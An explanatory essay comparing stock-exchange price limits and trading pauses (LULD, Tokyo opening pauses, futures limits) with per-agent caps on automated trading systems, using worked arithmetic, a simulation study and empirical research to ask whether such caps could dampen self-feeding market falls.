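# Can limits on automated decisions dampen panic? Stock-market price limits and AI agents

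## What price limits cap and what limits on agents cap

Stock exchanges limit how far a share's price may move in a short time. Some forbid trades outside a band around a recent price, some stop trading for a few minutes after a large move, and the US exchanges do both. These rules are called circuit breakers, a general name for any rule that automatically slows or stops activity once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. (The name is also used for two separate subjects, a software pattern that cuts off calls to a failing service and a technique that interrupts harmful output inside a language model.) Almost every stock exchange in a developed economy has a circuit breaker, with rare exceptions such as Australia's, according to Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*.

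Companies that run automated systems use another kind of limit, which caps what a single agent may do, hold or lose. An agent is an automated system that decides and acts without a person approving each step. Trading algorithms are the longest-established agents, and systems built on language models are newer. Exchanges hope that their own limits stop panic. It is an open question whether caps on single agents would do the same when many agents react to one another faster than people can step in. The Bank of England raised a version of this question in 2026 when it asked about circuit breakers for AI. Both kinds of limit are described in terms of caps, thresholds and halts, so it is easy to assume that they do the same job.

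### A fall that feeds on itself

A panic is a fall in which each participant's defensive action worsens the signal that makes others act. In a stock market, that signal is usually the price.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and many of its owners have left stop-loss orders with their brokers, which sell automatically once a loss reaches a set threshold. A fund that needs cash sells a large block, and the price slips to $97. That triggers the stop-losses set at $97, and those sales push the price down to $95, which triggers more of them. The price keeps falling even though each owner took a sensible precaution and the company is worth the same as it was an hour ago. Investors who sell by hand can produce the same pattern more slowly.

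By contrast, when a company loses a lawsuit that costs it $10 a share, its price drops to $90 and stays there because the company is worth less. There is no good reason to prevent that fall, and delaying it means some buyers pay too much in the meantime. In the first minute, the two falls may look identical to anyone who sees only prices, so a rule that acts on prices alone has to work for both.

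### Limits on prices

A price limit forbids trades in one security outside a set band around a reference price but allows trading inside the band. In Shanghai in 2019, the band for ordinary shares extended 10% either side of the previous session's price. A trading pause temporarily stops all trading in one security and usually ends with an auction. A market-wide halt stops trading in all stocks at once. In the US, this happens when the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close.

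The market-wide halt dates back to the crash of October 1987, after which the Brady Commission's 1988 report backed the idea. The US rules for single stocks followed the crash of 6 May 2010, when hundreds of securities briefly traded at prices 60% or more away from their levels just before.

Under the first of those single-stock rules, if a stock moved 10% within five minutes, its home exchange paused trading in it for at least five minutes. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a staff paper of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), point out that completed trades triggered the pause, so at least one trade at a bad price had to happen first, and a single mistaken trade could halt a stock that had nothing wrong with it. Starting in 2013, the exchanges replaced the rule with Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which combines a moving price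 band for each stock with a five-minute pause and checks quoted prices before any trade takes place.

LULD starts from a reference price. Two central data processors, which merge the quotes and trades of all US exchanges, take the plain average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. They replace the old reference price only if the new one differs from it by at least 1%, and only after the old one has stood for 30 seconds. Around the reference price they draw a band:

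lower band = reference price × (1 − p)

upper band = reference price × (1 + p)

When a share costs more than $3, p is 5% for the larger companies and the more heavily traded exchange-traded products (funds whose shares trade like stocks), and 10% for nearly all others (LULD Plan Operating Committee, *Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). At a reference price of $100, a large company's share therefore has a band from $95 to $105, and a small company's has one from $90 to $110. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day the 5% doubles, so the large company's band also becomes $90 to $110. Shares at $3 or less have wider bands, in percentage terms, all day.

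Suppose the large company's share price falls until the best offer in the whole market is $95 and the best bid is lower. Nobody may trade below $95, so the stock enters what the rule calls a limit state, which can last up to 15 seconds. During that time the reference price is frozen and trades can happen only at $95. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or sellers withdraw them, the limit state ends and trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause in every US market where it trades. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction, in which it gathers buy and sell orders and matches them at one price. That price becomes the next reference price, and a new band forms around it.

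LULD limits how fast a share's price can fall, but not how far, because the band follows the average. If the five-minute average slides from $100 to $98, the band moves to $93.10 and $102.90. A share that falls steadily can lose a third of its value in a day without touching its band.

Stocks reach the band far more often than they pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025, about 389 on an average trading day, and 10,763 pauses, so roughly eight in nine limit states ended without a pause. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the 15 seconds drew in buyers or whether the offers at the band would have disappeared anyway. About 65% of the pauses were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more, which make up 41% of the symbols.

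The width of the band is a matter of judgement, and people in the market disagree about it. In 2023 the exchanges proposed narrowing the band from 10% to 5% for most exchange-traded products that had the 10% band. They examined trades that the narrower band would have blocked and found that more than 60% of the time the price had moved back five and ten minutes later, which suggested that those investors had traded at temporary, unrepresentative prices. But the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) rejected the change because the exchanges had not demonstrated that it met the legal standard for amending the plan.

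A newer US rule sets a price band without an automatic pause. The main US exchanges began opening overnight, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets a fixed band for those hours. The band runs from 20% below to 20% above the day's closing price, or the last standard-size trade as of 7:45 p.m. if that puts the limit further out. For a share that stood at $100 both times, the band is $80 to $120 all night. If the price falls to $80, trading continues, but not below $80. The listing exchange can still halt the stock, which then stays halted until the overnight session ends. Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of US trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News in *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), so a five-minute pause at 2 a.m. would presumably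 bring back few buyers.

### Limits on a single agent

Suppose an agent trades one stock for a pension fund. Its operator can set per-action limits, such as a size limit of 2,000 shares per order or a rate limit of ten orders a minute. The operator can also set per-position limits, which cap the agent's position in the stock, such as a holding limit of 50,000 shares or a loss limit of $100,000. Finally, a full stop, often called a kill switch, shuts the agent off.

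When an agent reaches its loss limit, the operator can freeze it so that it keeps its shares, or the limit can work as a stop-loss that forces it to sell. In a falling market, a freeze removes a possible seller while a stop-loss adds a certain one, although the two look alike in a list of safeguards.

Some of these limits are mandatory in the US. SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to the brokers through whom orders reach an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate for each customer". The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders outside set price or size parameters, either one at a time or over a short period. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that the rule covers every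 order, whether a trader types it or a computer generates it. Only the broker may adjust the financial thresholds during the day, so a customer whose agent has reached one cannot raise it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, calls for firms to test whether these controls actually block orders.

The EU's counterpart, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known in the industry as RTS 6, is more detailed and applies specifically to firms that trade by algorithm. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions, and the number of trading venues. Each order must also stay within separate caps on value and volume, and a further cap limits messages, meaning new orders, changes and cancellations. A throttle switches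 the trading system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

RTS 6 also requires that a firm be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue. The firm would still hold whatever it had already bought, so the regulation separately requires arrangements to manage open positions and to shut down without creating disorderly trading. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may submit an order that its own controls have blocked if its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it.

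Both rules require size limits. The EU rule also requires rate limits, through message caps and the throttle, and the US rule's checks over a short period come close to a rate limit. The requirements for holding limits are less consistent. Rule 15c3-5 caps a customer's total exposure but requires finer limits for each security only "where appropriate", while RTS 6 requires position limits before deployment and further position controls for derivatives. Neither rule explicitly mentions a loss limit, although the market-risk limits in RTS 6 may amount to one in practice.

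### An outcome and an input

A price limit caps an outcome that everyone's orders produce together. An agent limit caps one participant's input.

A sell order for 400 shares passes a size limit of 2,000 whether it is the only sell order in that second or one of five thousand. The broker compares it with a limit set for that customer and cannot see the orders that other brokers are letting through at the same moment. Rule 15c3-5 is meant to keep out mistakes and keep brokers solvent, and a panicked investor's sale of ordinary size at the going price is not a mistake in that sense. The SEC staff do describe errors at one firm cascading through the market, but their remedy is to stop the erroneous order at its source, which cannot work when every order in the cascade is valid.

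The band at $95, by contrast, applies whether the seller is one faulty algorithm or ten thousand worried savers. But it doesn't protect the owner of an agent that steadily buys a worthless share all day without ever moving the price by more than a few cents. A holding limit would stop that agent.

| | Price limit with pause (LULD) | Limit on one agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The quoted price of one stock, against its average over the last five minutes | One participant's orders, messages, holdings or losses |
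| Who enforces it | All trading venues, with bands from two central processors | The broker (Rule 15c3-5) or the trading firm itself (RTS 6) |
| What happens to blocked actions | Quotes outside the band cannot execute; after 15 seconds at the band, all trading in the stock stops | The order never reaches the exchange; other participants trade on |
| How activity resumes | For everyone at once, through an auction after five minutes | With the next order inside the limit, or when staff switch the agent back on |

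RTS 6 requires firms to run price collars, which block orders priced outside set parameters. A collar resembles an exchange's price limit because both use price as the test, but a collar blocks only that firm's orders. If the price keeps falling, the rest of the market can still trade at levels the firm's collar would block.

LULD works because a stock has one price that reflects everybody's orders, the processors publish the price bands to the whole market, and every venue has to respect them. A limit on an agent doesn't require any of this, because a company can cap its own agent's spending or the number of messages it sends without knowing what other companies' agents are doing.

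## How a cap can stop a fall that feeds on itself

A panic continues only as long as each fall in prices triggers enough new selling to cause the next one. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), or Brady Commission, traced this pattern in the crash of October 1987. Bad trade figures and a tax proposal started the decline. Lower prices then triggered mechanical selling by institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as the market drops. Other institutions expected more of these sales and sold ahead of them, which pushed prices down and set off another round of mechanical selling. US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value over the four trading days of the crash, though only 3% of US publicly traded shares changed hands.

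A limit can weaken this loop by holding back some selling or by giving buyers time to arrive. Most economic arguments for price limits and pauses concern the second effect.

### Time for buyers and information to arrive

During a fast fall, investors who would buy at the lower price may not be watching or may not have cash ready. A pause lets their orders collect for the reopening auction. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's 2012 review for the UK government, lists this among the original reasons for the rules, because when nearly all orders are on one side, a batch should produce a better price than a string of hurried sales. Similarly, in a 1994 model by Kodres and O'Brien, a halt helps dealers who cannot monitor the market all the time. However, Sifat and Mohamad describe a 1996 objection that traders who expect a halt to alert them have less reason to watch between halts,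 so fewer may be present when a fall begins.

An agent with cash and a reason to buy would do just as well as a human buyer, and would probably arrive sooner. But a pause helps only if it brings in new buyers. If the agents watching a share all use similar models, they may all still want to sell five minutes later. The useful newcomers would then be people who judge the share differently or control money that the agents cannot use.

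Time also lets information spread. Greenwald and Stein, who had both worked on the task force's staff, developed this argument in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). Suppose a share drops from $100 to $95 and an investor considers buying. A market order buys at whatever price is available when it arrives, while a limit order sets a maximum price. Neither lets the investor offer to buy 10,000 shares if the seller only needs cash but none if the seller knows the company is failing. Neither can depend on how many other buyers appear.

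In Greenwald and Stein's models, well-informed buyers who could profit by stepping in stay away because they do not know what price they will get. The price therefore moves away from the level that would balance supply and demand if traders could take all the relevant information into account, and it moves further when the wave of orders is larger. A well-designed pause can supply some of the missing information, for instance if the exchange publishes how far sell orders outnumber buy orders.

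During the 1987 crash, the Tel Aviv exchange published order imbalances for an hour before its auctions. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993), in *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers*, found that the exchange's trading halts reduced the initial loss and the imbalance at the next day's opening, but had no effect on the long-run response of prices. These results fit the view that a pause can attract buyers. They also fit the economist Eugene Fama's objection, reported by Subrahmanyam, that a price limit may only delay the arrival of the true price.

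Agents lack this information as much as people do, because it concerns what other traders intend, and speed does not reveal that. Whether an agent can use it once it arrives depends on the agent's design. A program with a fixed selling rule will ignore anything the rule leaves out. Agents built on language models can reason about each decision, and *Agents Are Not Algorithms* (Cheng, Granger and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning effort and market speed as variables in testing them. Such an agent could in principle use a pause much as a person would, though it might need seconds rather than minutes.

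A pause in trading may do little good if it reveals no new information. *Circuit Breakers With Uncertainty About the Presence of Informed Agents* (2002) describes laboratory markets in which traders knew only the probability that someone held private information. Traders appeared to conclude wrongly that others knew more than they did, and prices moved away from fundamental value. Circuit breakers served no useful purpose in these markets.

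### Errors and unpaid losses

After the crash of May 2010, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices (IT Brew, 2025). A market-maker then at Goldman Sachs recalled wondering whether the prices were an error and whether the trades would stand. Buyers who don't know whether a purchase will count have a good reason to wait. A price limit removes much of that doubt by preventing trades at such extreme prices.

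A limit can block an error even if there is no human trader on either side, but a person or another program must find the fault before the faulty agent resumes. Limits on agents suit this job well because regulators designed them partly to keep out mistakes. Subrahmanyam accepts that a price-triggered halt may help against a rogue algorithm, but argues that one badly designed program does not justify broad restrictions on trading.

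A different argument for price limits comes from futures markets. A futures contract commits two traders to a later trade at a price they fix now. Every day, the exchange's clearing house collects money from the losing side and pays the winning side. Each side also leaves a deposit, called margin, in case it cannot pay. A trader whose loss exceeds the deposit may prefer to walk away. Brennan (1986), in *A theory of price limits in futures markets*, showed that a price limit can make this less likely, so the exchange could ask for smaller deposits.

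Suppose the deposit is $6 and the price would fall by $10 in free trading. The trader sees that staying in the contract costs $4 more than the deposit, and so defaults. Under a $5 limit, the day's recorded loss is $5, which the deposit covers, and the trader does not know whether the full fall will be $6 or $10. Paying the loss and staying in may now look worthwhile.

This works only if the trader receives no accurate price signals while the limit locks the price, an assumption that Hall and Kofman (2001), in *Regulatory Tools and Price Changes in Futures Markets*, identify as crucial. Chou, Lin and Yu (2005), in *Risk aversion and price limits in futures markets*, found that traders must also not be very averse to risk. Chou, Lin and Yu (2000), in *Price limits, margin requirements, and default risk*, had earlier modelled a further period to which the unpaid part of the loss carried over.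 They found that limits could still lower margins and eliminate default if traders received no other information, but that interrupting trading imposed its own cost.

This argument for limits depends more than any other on traders being slow or poorly informed. An agent that follows the related shares, options and foreign markets may estimate the hidden price within seconds, which would remove most of the benefit.

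The unpaid part of the loss is also, in effect, an interest-free loan from winners to losers. On Friday 13 October 1989, S&P 500 futures stopped at their price limit, and on Monday they opened 5 index points lower. Moser (1990), in *Circuit breakers*, put the weekend loan at $58.6 million, but that appears to be an arithmetical slip, since 5 points on 117,202 contracts, at $500 a point, come to $293 million. The exchange's book equity was $79.3 million at the end of 1988. A limit that discourages default on Friday may therefore expose the clearing house to a larger default on Monday.

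A pause can also help investors who buy shares with borrowed money. When prices fall, brokers demand extra cash and sell the shares of customers who do not provide it. Subrahmanyam points out that a halt gives customers time to pay, which prevents some of those forced sales. The benefit depends on how quickly banks and company treasurers can move cash, so it remains even if agents do all the trading. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, also suggest that a market-wide halt could reduce forced sales by making very large daily price ranges rarer, although investors in their model anticipate the halt and act before it.

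### How small the cap has to be

The arithmetic of a capped panic is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose N identical agents hold the same share. After each fall, every agent sells β shares for each percentage point of the fall, up to a cap of q shares per round. Other investors buy D shares per round. Price impact, λ, is how far the price moves for each share of net selling. Then:

next fall = min(λNβ × last fall, λNq) − λD, and never less than zero

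Suppose 400 agents each sell 3 shares for every percentage point the price falls, buyers want 900 shares a round, and the price impact is 0.001% per share. All falls are percentages of the starting price, so they can be added up. The share opens 5% down.

Without a cap, each agent sells 15 shares, for a total of 6,000. These sales alone would lower the price by 6%, but buyers offset 0.9 percentage points of that, so the next fall is 5.1% and the one after it is 5.22%. The ratio of each fall to the previous one, called the loop gain, is only about 1.02, but the falls grow whenever it is above one.

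With a cap of 13 shares, the agents can sell only 5,200 shares in the first round, and the next fall is 4.3%. Each agent now wants to sell 12.9 shares, which the cap allows. From then on the cap no longer limits sales, because the falls are small enough for the buyers to make each one smaller than the last. With a cap of 14 shares, the next fall is 4.7%, and so is every fall after that.

| Cap per agent per round | First three falls after the opening 5% | What happens |
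|---|---|---|
| None | 5.10%, 5.22%, 5.36% | The falls keep growing |
| 14 shares | 4.70%, 4.70%, 4.70% | The falls continue at the same size |
| 13 shares | 4.30%, 4.26%, 4.21% | Selling dies out after a total fall of about 60% |
| 10 shares | 3.10%, 2.82%, 2.48% | Selling dies out after a total fall of about 18% |
| 5 shares | 1.10%, 0.42%, 0% | Selling dies out after a total fall of about 6.5% |

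The dividing line is a fall of 4.5%. At that size, each agent sells 13.5 shares, and the selling that the buyers do not absorb produces another fall of exactly 4.5%. Smaller falls shrink and larger ones grow. If g stands for λNβ, which is 1.2 here, and g is above one, a cap stops a fall that would otherwise grow only if:

q < (D / N) × g / (g − 1)

The right-hand side is 13.5 in the example. It is proportional to D, so whether a given cap works depends on the buyers. If they take 800 shares a round instead of 900, the threshold drops to 12. The cap of 13, which worked before, now leaves the share price falling 4.4% every round, even though no agent has broken its limit. An operator who sets the cap in a calm week has to guess how many buyers will remain in a panic. Doubling the number of agents would also double the permitted selling without adding any buyers.

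Even a cap on the right side of the threshold can be nearly useless. Most people would not call an intervention successful if the total fall was still 60%, so an operator would want a cap well below 13.

A pause acts on D instead. If the agents' sell orders stay the same while two rounds' worth of buy orders collect, the next fall is 4.2%, and the selling then dies out without a cap. The benefit shrinks if the agents keep adding sell orders during the pause. *Circuit breakers and market runs* notes that the right trigger for a halt is often unclear, and that a badly chosen one may cause a run instead of containing it.

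The example also assumes that agents drop any sell orders they can't complete. If each agent instead carries the two shares that the cap of 13 held back into the next round, the falls stay at 4.3% for another twenty rounds while the agents work through the backlog.

### A simulated market with faulty sell orders

Blocked orders that wait in line turn out to matter in a much richer model too. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated a market in one share to find out whether a price limit or a trading pause does more to contain a crash. (They call the pause a circuit breaker.)

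Their market has 1,000 agents that take turns placing an order for one share. Each agent's price forecast combines a pull towards the share's fundamental value, a tendency to follow recent price trends, and random noise. The fundamental value stays at 10,000 throughout. Unmatched orders expire after 10,000 steps, where a step is normally one agent's turn.

From step 30,000 to step 60,000, a fault in the simulation gives each order a 15% chance of becoming an immediate sale at the best price any buyer is offering. The falling price also triggers stop-losses. Each agent's trigger is 1,000 to 3,000 points below its own estimate of the fair price. Once the price falls below that trigger, each of the agent's orders has up to a 35% chance of becoming an immediate sale. That chance declines to zero over the next 10,000 to 100,000 steps, as the agent learns that the fair price has not changed.

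In a sample run without any rule, the price kept falling until about step 72,000, long after the faulty orders had ended, because the stop-losses and trend-following kept pushing it down.

Mizuta and Yagi then tried two rules that share the same two settings, a band width and a time window. Both compare the current price with the price one window earlier. Under the price limit, the exchange moves any sell order priced below the band up to the band's lower edge. Under the pause, reaching the edge stops everyone from placing or cancelling orders for a while. They took four conditions for a useful price limit from earlier work by Mizuta and colleagues:

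- The band width divided by the window must be smaller than the speed of the fall. Otherwise the band moves down as fast as the price and never gets in its way.
- The band must be wider than the price's ordinary variation over one window.
- The window must be shorter than the period of faulty orders.
- The band must be narrower than the total fall it is meant to prevent.

They chose settings that met the last three conditions and let the first one vary. The unregulated price fell at about 0.052 points per step, so a band of 100 points meets the first condition with a window of 2,000 steps (0.05 per step) but not with a window of 1,000 (0.1 per step). They ran 35 combinations 100 times each. Some of the average falls, in points from the starting value of 10,000, are listed below, with the price limit before the slash and the pause after it.

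| Band width | Window 1,000 | Window 2,000 | Window 5,000 | Window 10,000 | Window 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 577 / 297 | 302 / 207 | 134 / 107 | 79 / 58 | 52 / 43 |
| 100 | 2,000 / 1,222 | 1,296 / 869 | 612 / 520 | 315 / 315 | 209 / 208 |
| 200 | 2,194 / 1,954 | 2,111 / 1,522 | 1,140 / 821 | 615 / 614 | 408 / 407 |
| 500 | 2,054 / 2,054 | 2,054 / 2,054 | 2,053 / 2,038 | 1,419 / 1,061 | 906 / 503 |
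| 1,000 | 2,054 / 2,054 | 2,054 / 2,054 | 2,054 / 2,054 | 2,054 / 2,054 | 1,433 / 1,006 |

When the band was too wide to have any effect, the share lost 2,054 points, about a fifth of its value. Narrow bands with long windows prevented nearly all of that loss, presumably in part because the price never fell far enough to trigger many stop-losses, so the loop barely started. A badly matched price limit could make the fall slightly deeper. With a band of 200 points and a window of 1,000 steps, the average fall was 2,194 points.

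Mizuta and Yagi conclude that the two rules are about equally effective when the window is 10,000 steps or longer. Their results support this for bands of up to 200 points, but with wider bands the pause did clearly better even at those window lengths. With shorter windows, the pause usually did better.

They attribute the difference to what happens to blocked sell orders. The price limit moves these orders to the lower edge of the band, where they stay until they expire after 10,000 steps. If the window is shorter than that, the edge moves down before the old orders have expired, and new ones collect at the next level. Buyers then have to fill the sell orders at each level before the price can rise. In one run with a band of 20 points and a window of 2,000 steps, 1,255 shares were on offer within 100 points above the market price when the fault ended. The number was 250 or fewer under both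 the pause and a variant of the price limit that deletes blocked orders.

That variant tests the explanation. With the same band and window, deleting the orders reduced the gap between the price limit and the pause from 95 points to 3. With a band of 100 points and a window of 1,000 steps, it reduced the gap only from 778 points to 418, so the pile of orders accounts for a little under half of the gap there. Mizuta and Yagi consider the variant unrealistic because real investors would learn to place their orders exactly at the limit.

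The pause works partly because the simulation's clock keeps running during it. The fault ends at step 60,000 whether or not anyone is trading, and the agents keep revising their estimates during the pause. Each pause therefore shortens the time in which faulty orders and stop-losses can do damage. A real agent that stopped and then resumed with the same fault would gain nothing from the wait.

Mizuta and Yagi warn that their preference for the pause applies only when erroneous orders cause the fall and the rule covers individual stocks. The results might differ if the share's fundamental value dropped, or if the rule covered a whole index. Real traders also sometimes rush to sell as the price nears the limit, but the simulated agents do not. And because the fundamental value never changes in the simulation, every prevented fall counts as a success and the harm of blocking a justified fall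 is never measured, which favours the narrowest bands.

Each of the 1,000 agents in this market could sell at most one share per turn and had to wait for all the others to take a turn before taking another, although nothing capped its total position. Even with these tight limits on the agents, the share lost a fifth of its value when there was no effective rule on its price.

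## What pauses and price limits did to the stocks they stopped

Researchers can simulate the same crash with and without a pause, but on a real exchange they can't see what a paused stock would have done if trading had continued. Volatility, the size of a price's swings, is usually high after a pause, but a stock that has just dropped 10% would probably stay volatile even without one. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, and much of their disagreement comes from the groups they chose.

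### Limit hits and near misses

Kim and Rhee (1997), in *Price limit performance*, studied the Tokyo exchange's daily price limits from 1989 to 1992. Critics had made three charges against such limits:

- **Volatility spillover.** The limit spreads a large move over several days instead of making it smaller.
- **Delayed price discovery.** The limit keeps the price away from the level that buyers and sellers would settle on, so the price goes on moving in the same direction the next day.
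- **Trading interference.** People who could not trade on the day of the limit trade later instead, so the following days are unusually busy.

Supporters claimed that limits lower volatility, counter overreaction and do not get in the way of trading.

Suppose a share may fall by at most 100 yen in a day. Kim and Rhee compared shares that fell the full 100 yen with near misses, which fell at least 90 yen, or at least 80 yen, but didn't reach the limit. They did the same for rises, and followed each share from ten days before the event to ten days after. If limits calm a market, shares that hit the limit should settle down sooner than near misses. The evidence instead supported all three criticisms of price limits.

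This method compares shares that had shocks of different sizes. A share that falls 90 yen has usually finished falling, while one stopped by a 100-yen limit might have fallen 130 without it. The bigger shock might make the share at the limit more volatile and more heavily traded the next day even if the limit did no harm. The result on price discovery is harder to dismiss, because if a company is worth 130 yen less per share, a 100-yen limit delays the last 30 yen of the fall until the next day.

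In *Ex-post effects of circuit breakers in crisis and calm markets*, Sifat and Mohamad applied much the same method to Malaysia, which has an unusually wide daily limit of 30%. Their data run from 1994 to 2017, and their near misses are moves of at least 25%. In all six periods they examined, shares that had hit the upper limit were less volatile the next day, on average, than near misses, while shares that had hit the lower limit were more volatile. If shares that hit a limit were more volatile only because they had had a bigger shock, those that hit the upper limit should have been more volatile too. The Malaysian limit may therefore have calmed rises but not falls, even though it is supposed to stop panics.

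### Nasdaq before and after the rule

A daily limit can block trades until the next morning, whereas a trading pause lasts minutes. Hautsch and Horvath examined the five-minute pauses on Nasdaq in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (2017; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2019). They started with all 1,513 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, a period that covers both LULD and the rule it replaced. They kept the 195 pauses, in 166 stocks, that had steady trading before and after and no other pause within two hours.

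For comparison, they used the period from January 2009 to May 2010, when these pauses did not exist. They found 1,755 occasions when the same stocks moved more than 5% within five minutes, and matched them to the pauses by stock and direction. Each pause had about nine matches.

They then used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a stock's volatility rises from 40 to 200 around a pause, and from 40 to 120 around a similar price move in 2009. They would attribute 80 points of the rise around the pause to the price move, and the other 80 to the pause.

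After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as in the comparison cases and stayed high for about half an hour. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, was about 20% wider for the next hour, which made trading in a hurry more expensive. Both measures were already higher before the pause began, which suggests traders expected it.

Traders placed orders during the five-minute pauses and later cancelled about 70% of them, compared with more than 80% in normal conditions. More than half of the orders placed during a pause were still there when trading resumed. After a pause, traders also tended to trade against the original move, buying more after falls and selling more after rises than in the comparison cases. Supporters of pauses would expect this if a pause brings in buyers during a fall.

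To measure price discovery, Hautsch and Horvath defined the settled price as the first price after each event that held without a clear trend for at least ten minutes. They used the orders in the book to work out an implied price during the pause, and calculated how much of the move to the settled price had happened at each point. Two minutes after a sharp rise in the years without pauses, about 8% of the move was still to come. With a pause, the implied price was far from the settled price after 30 seconds but had reached it within a minute.

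The study found no such improvement for pauses that followed falls. Prices in the comparison group were already close to their later level soon after the drop, so a pause could do little to improve price discovery. During pauses after a fall, the implied price tended to recover a little, but it dropped again when trading resumed. The better price discovery the study is known for therefore comes from pauses that followed rises. The calculation leaves out 37 of the 195 pauses because the price did not settle within an hour.

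The results depend on how similar the two periods were. Hautsch and Horvath found no significant difference in average spreads, trading volume or volatility, but other things may have changed, such as the amount of high-speed trading. The comparison may also make pauses look worse than they are. Under the first rule, a stock had to move 10% to trigger a pause but only 5% to enter the comparison group, so some pauses may have followed larger shocks than their matches did.

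### Tokyo's accidental experiment

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo exchange from January 2014 to March 2021 and avoided comparing different years. Their order data came from Japan Exchange Group, which runs the exchange and published the paper in its working paper series.

Tokyo has short pauses as well as daily limits. If the price that would match buy and sell orders is too far from the last trade, the exchange pauses trading and displays a special quote to attract orders from the other side. Trading starts once new orders bring the price within the permitted range. Otherwise, the exchange widens the range every three minutes until it includes the price. Most of these pauses happen at the 9 a.m. opening, and the median pause lasts three minutes.

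Toyota's shares, for example, closed at 6,309 yen on 12 March 2020. At 9 a.m. the next day, during the market fall at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the orders pointed to a price of 5,850 yen. New buy orders arrived while the exchange widened the range three times, and trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen, a recovery of about a sixth of the fall.

The permitted range is a fixed number of yen that depends on the share's price. A share that closed at 999 yen pauses if the opening price would be more than 15 yen away, or 1.5%. A share that closed at 1,000 yen gets 30 yen, or 3%. The two companies may be alike in every important way, but the same piece of overnight news could pause one and not the other. Kasahara and Yamada used this accident of the rule as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the chance of a pause but should not affect later volatility in any other way.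 (A share's price also determines the smallest price step that traders can use, which might affect volatility, so they controlled for that.)

The calculation takes two steps. When the permitted range was one percentage point wider, a pause was 8.3 percentage points less likely, and volatility in the first half hour of trading was about 3.1% higher. If the range affects volatility only through pauses, then dividing the second effect by the first gives the effect of a pause:

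0.031 / −0.083 ≈ −0.37

This change in the logarithm of volatility means that a pause lowered volatility by about 31%. A simple comparison of paused and unpaused stocks, with the same controls, would have misleadingly shown volatility about 17% *higher* after a pause, because the unpaused stocks are a poor comparison group.

The effect faded to about 10% for the half hour that began 90 minutes after the opening. Spreads narrowed by 7.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent), a large change relative to the average spread of 17.1. However, the pauses did not make the opening price more accurate. At 9 a.m., the implied price was a worse guide to the day's closing price when a pause was under way, perhaps because traders were holding back their orders, but there was no detectable difference when trading began.

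Kasahara and Yamada also identified which orders caused the calm. Market orders mostly pushed in the direction of the original move, but they were outweighed by limit orders, which mostly pushed against it and often offered better prices than the current one. These limit orders came from the new buyers that pauses are supposed to attract. On average, though, only about 14% of the initial move had reversed by the time trading began.

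### Why the two studies disagree

| | Hautsch and Horvath | Kasahara and Yamada |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 195 on Nasdaq, during the trading day | 77,528 in Tokyo, at the morning opening |
| Move that triggers a pause | Usually 5% or 10% within minutes | Usually 1.5% to 3% from the last price |
| Length | Five minutes | As long as needed; median three minutes |
| Comparison | Similar moves before pauses existed | Stocks under the same rule with a wider or narrower range |
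| Volatility afterwards | About twice as high | About 31% lower |
| Spreads afterwards | About 20% wider | 7.6 basis points narrower |

The studies measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has pauses with one that does not, so their estimate includes everything traders do differently because they know a pause may come. Kasahara and Yamada's stocks all trade under the same rule, so most of that behaviour cancels out in their comparison. A pause rule may make large moves more turbulent overall even if each pause calms the stock it stops.

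The pauses also work differently, since a Tokyo pause usually delays the start of trading, while a Nasdaq pause interrupts trading that is already under way. Kasahara and Yamada's method measures the effect on borderline cases, stocks that paused only because their range happened to be narrow. These stocks moved by around 2%. A stock that opens 15% lower will pause whatever its range, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate.

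Kasahara and Yamada suggest another reason: the Nasdaq sample consists mainly of small companies whose shares trade less often. But in the 2017 version of their paper, Hautsch and Horvath say their sample tilts slightly towards large companies because they removed pauses in thinly traded stocks.

Small companies account for most US pauses overall. The LULD Plan Operating Committee recorded only about 0.4 pauses a day in 2025 among the shares of roughly 1,000 large companies, so a typical large company would pause about once in ten years. The large companies in the Tokyo study paused on 8.9% of mornings, or about 22 times a year. In the US, shares priced below 75 cents made up about 2.5% of symbols but had roughly 16% of the pauses. About 17% of all pauses came in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when prices are often unsettled anyway.

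US limits also took effect more often in 2025, with 22% more pauses and 29% more limit states than in 2024. The committee saw no need to change the bands, but its counts don't include price movements after each pause, so they can't settle the disagreement between the two studies.

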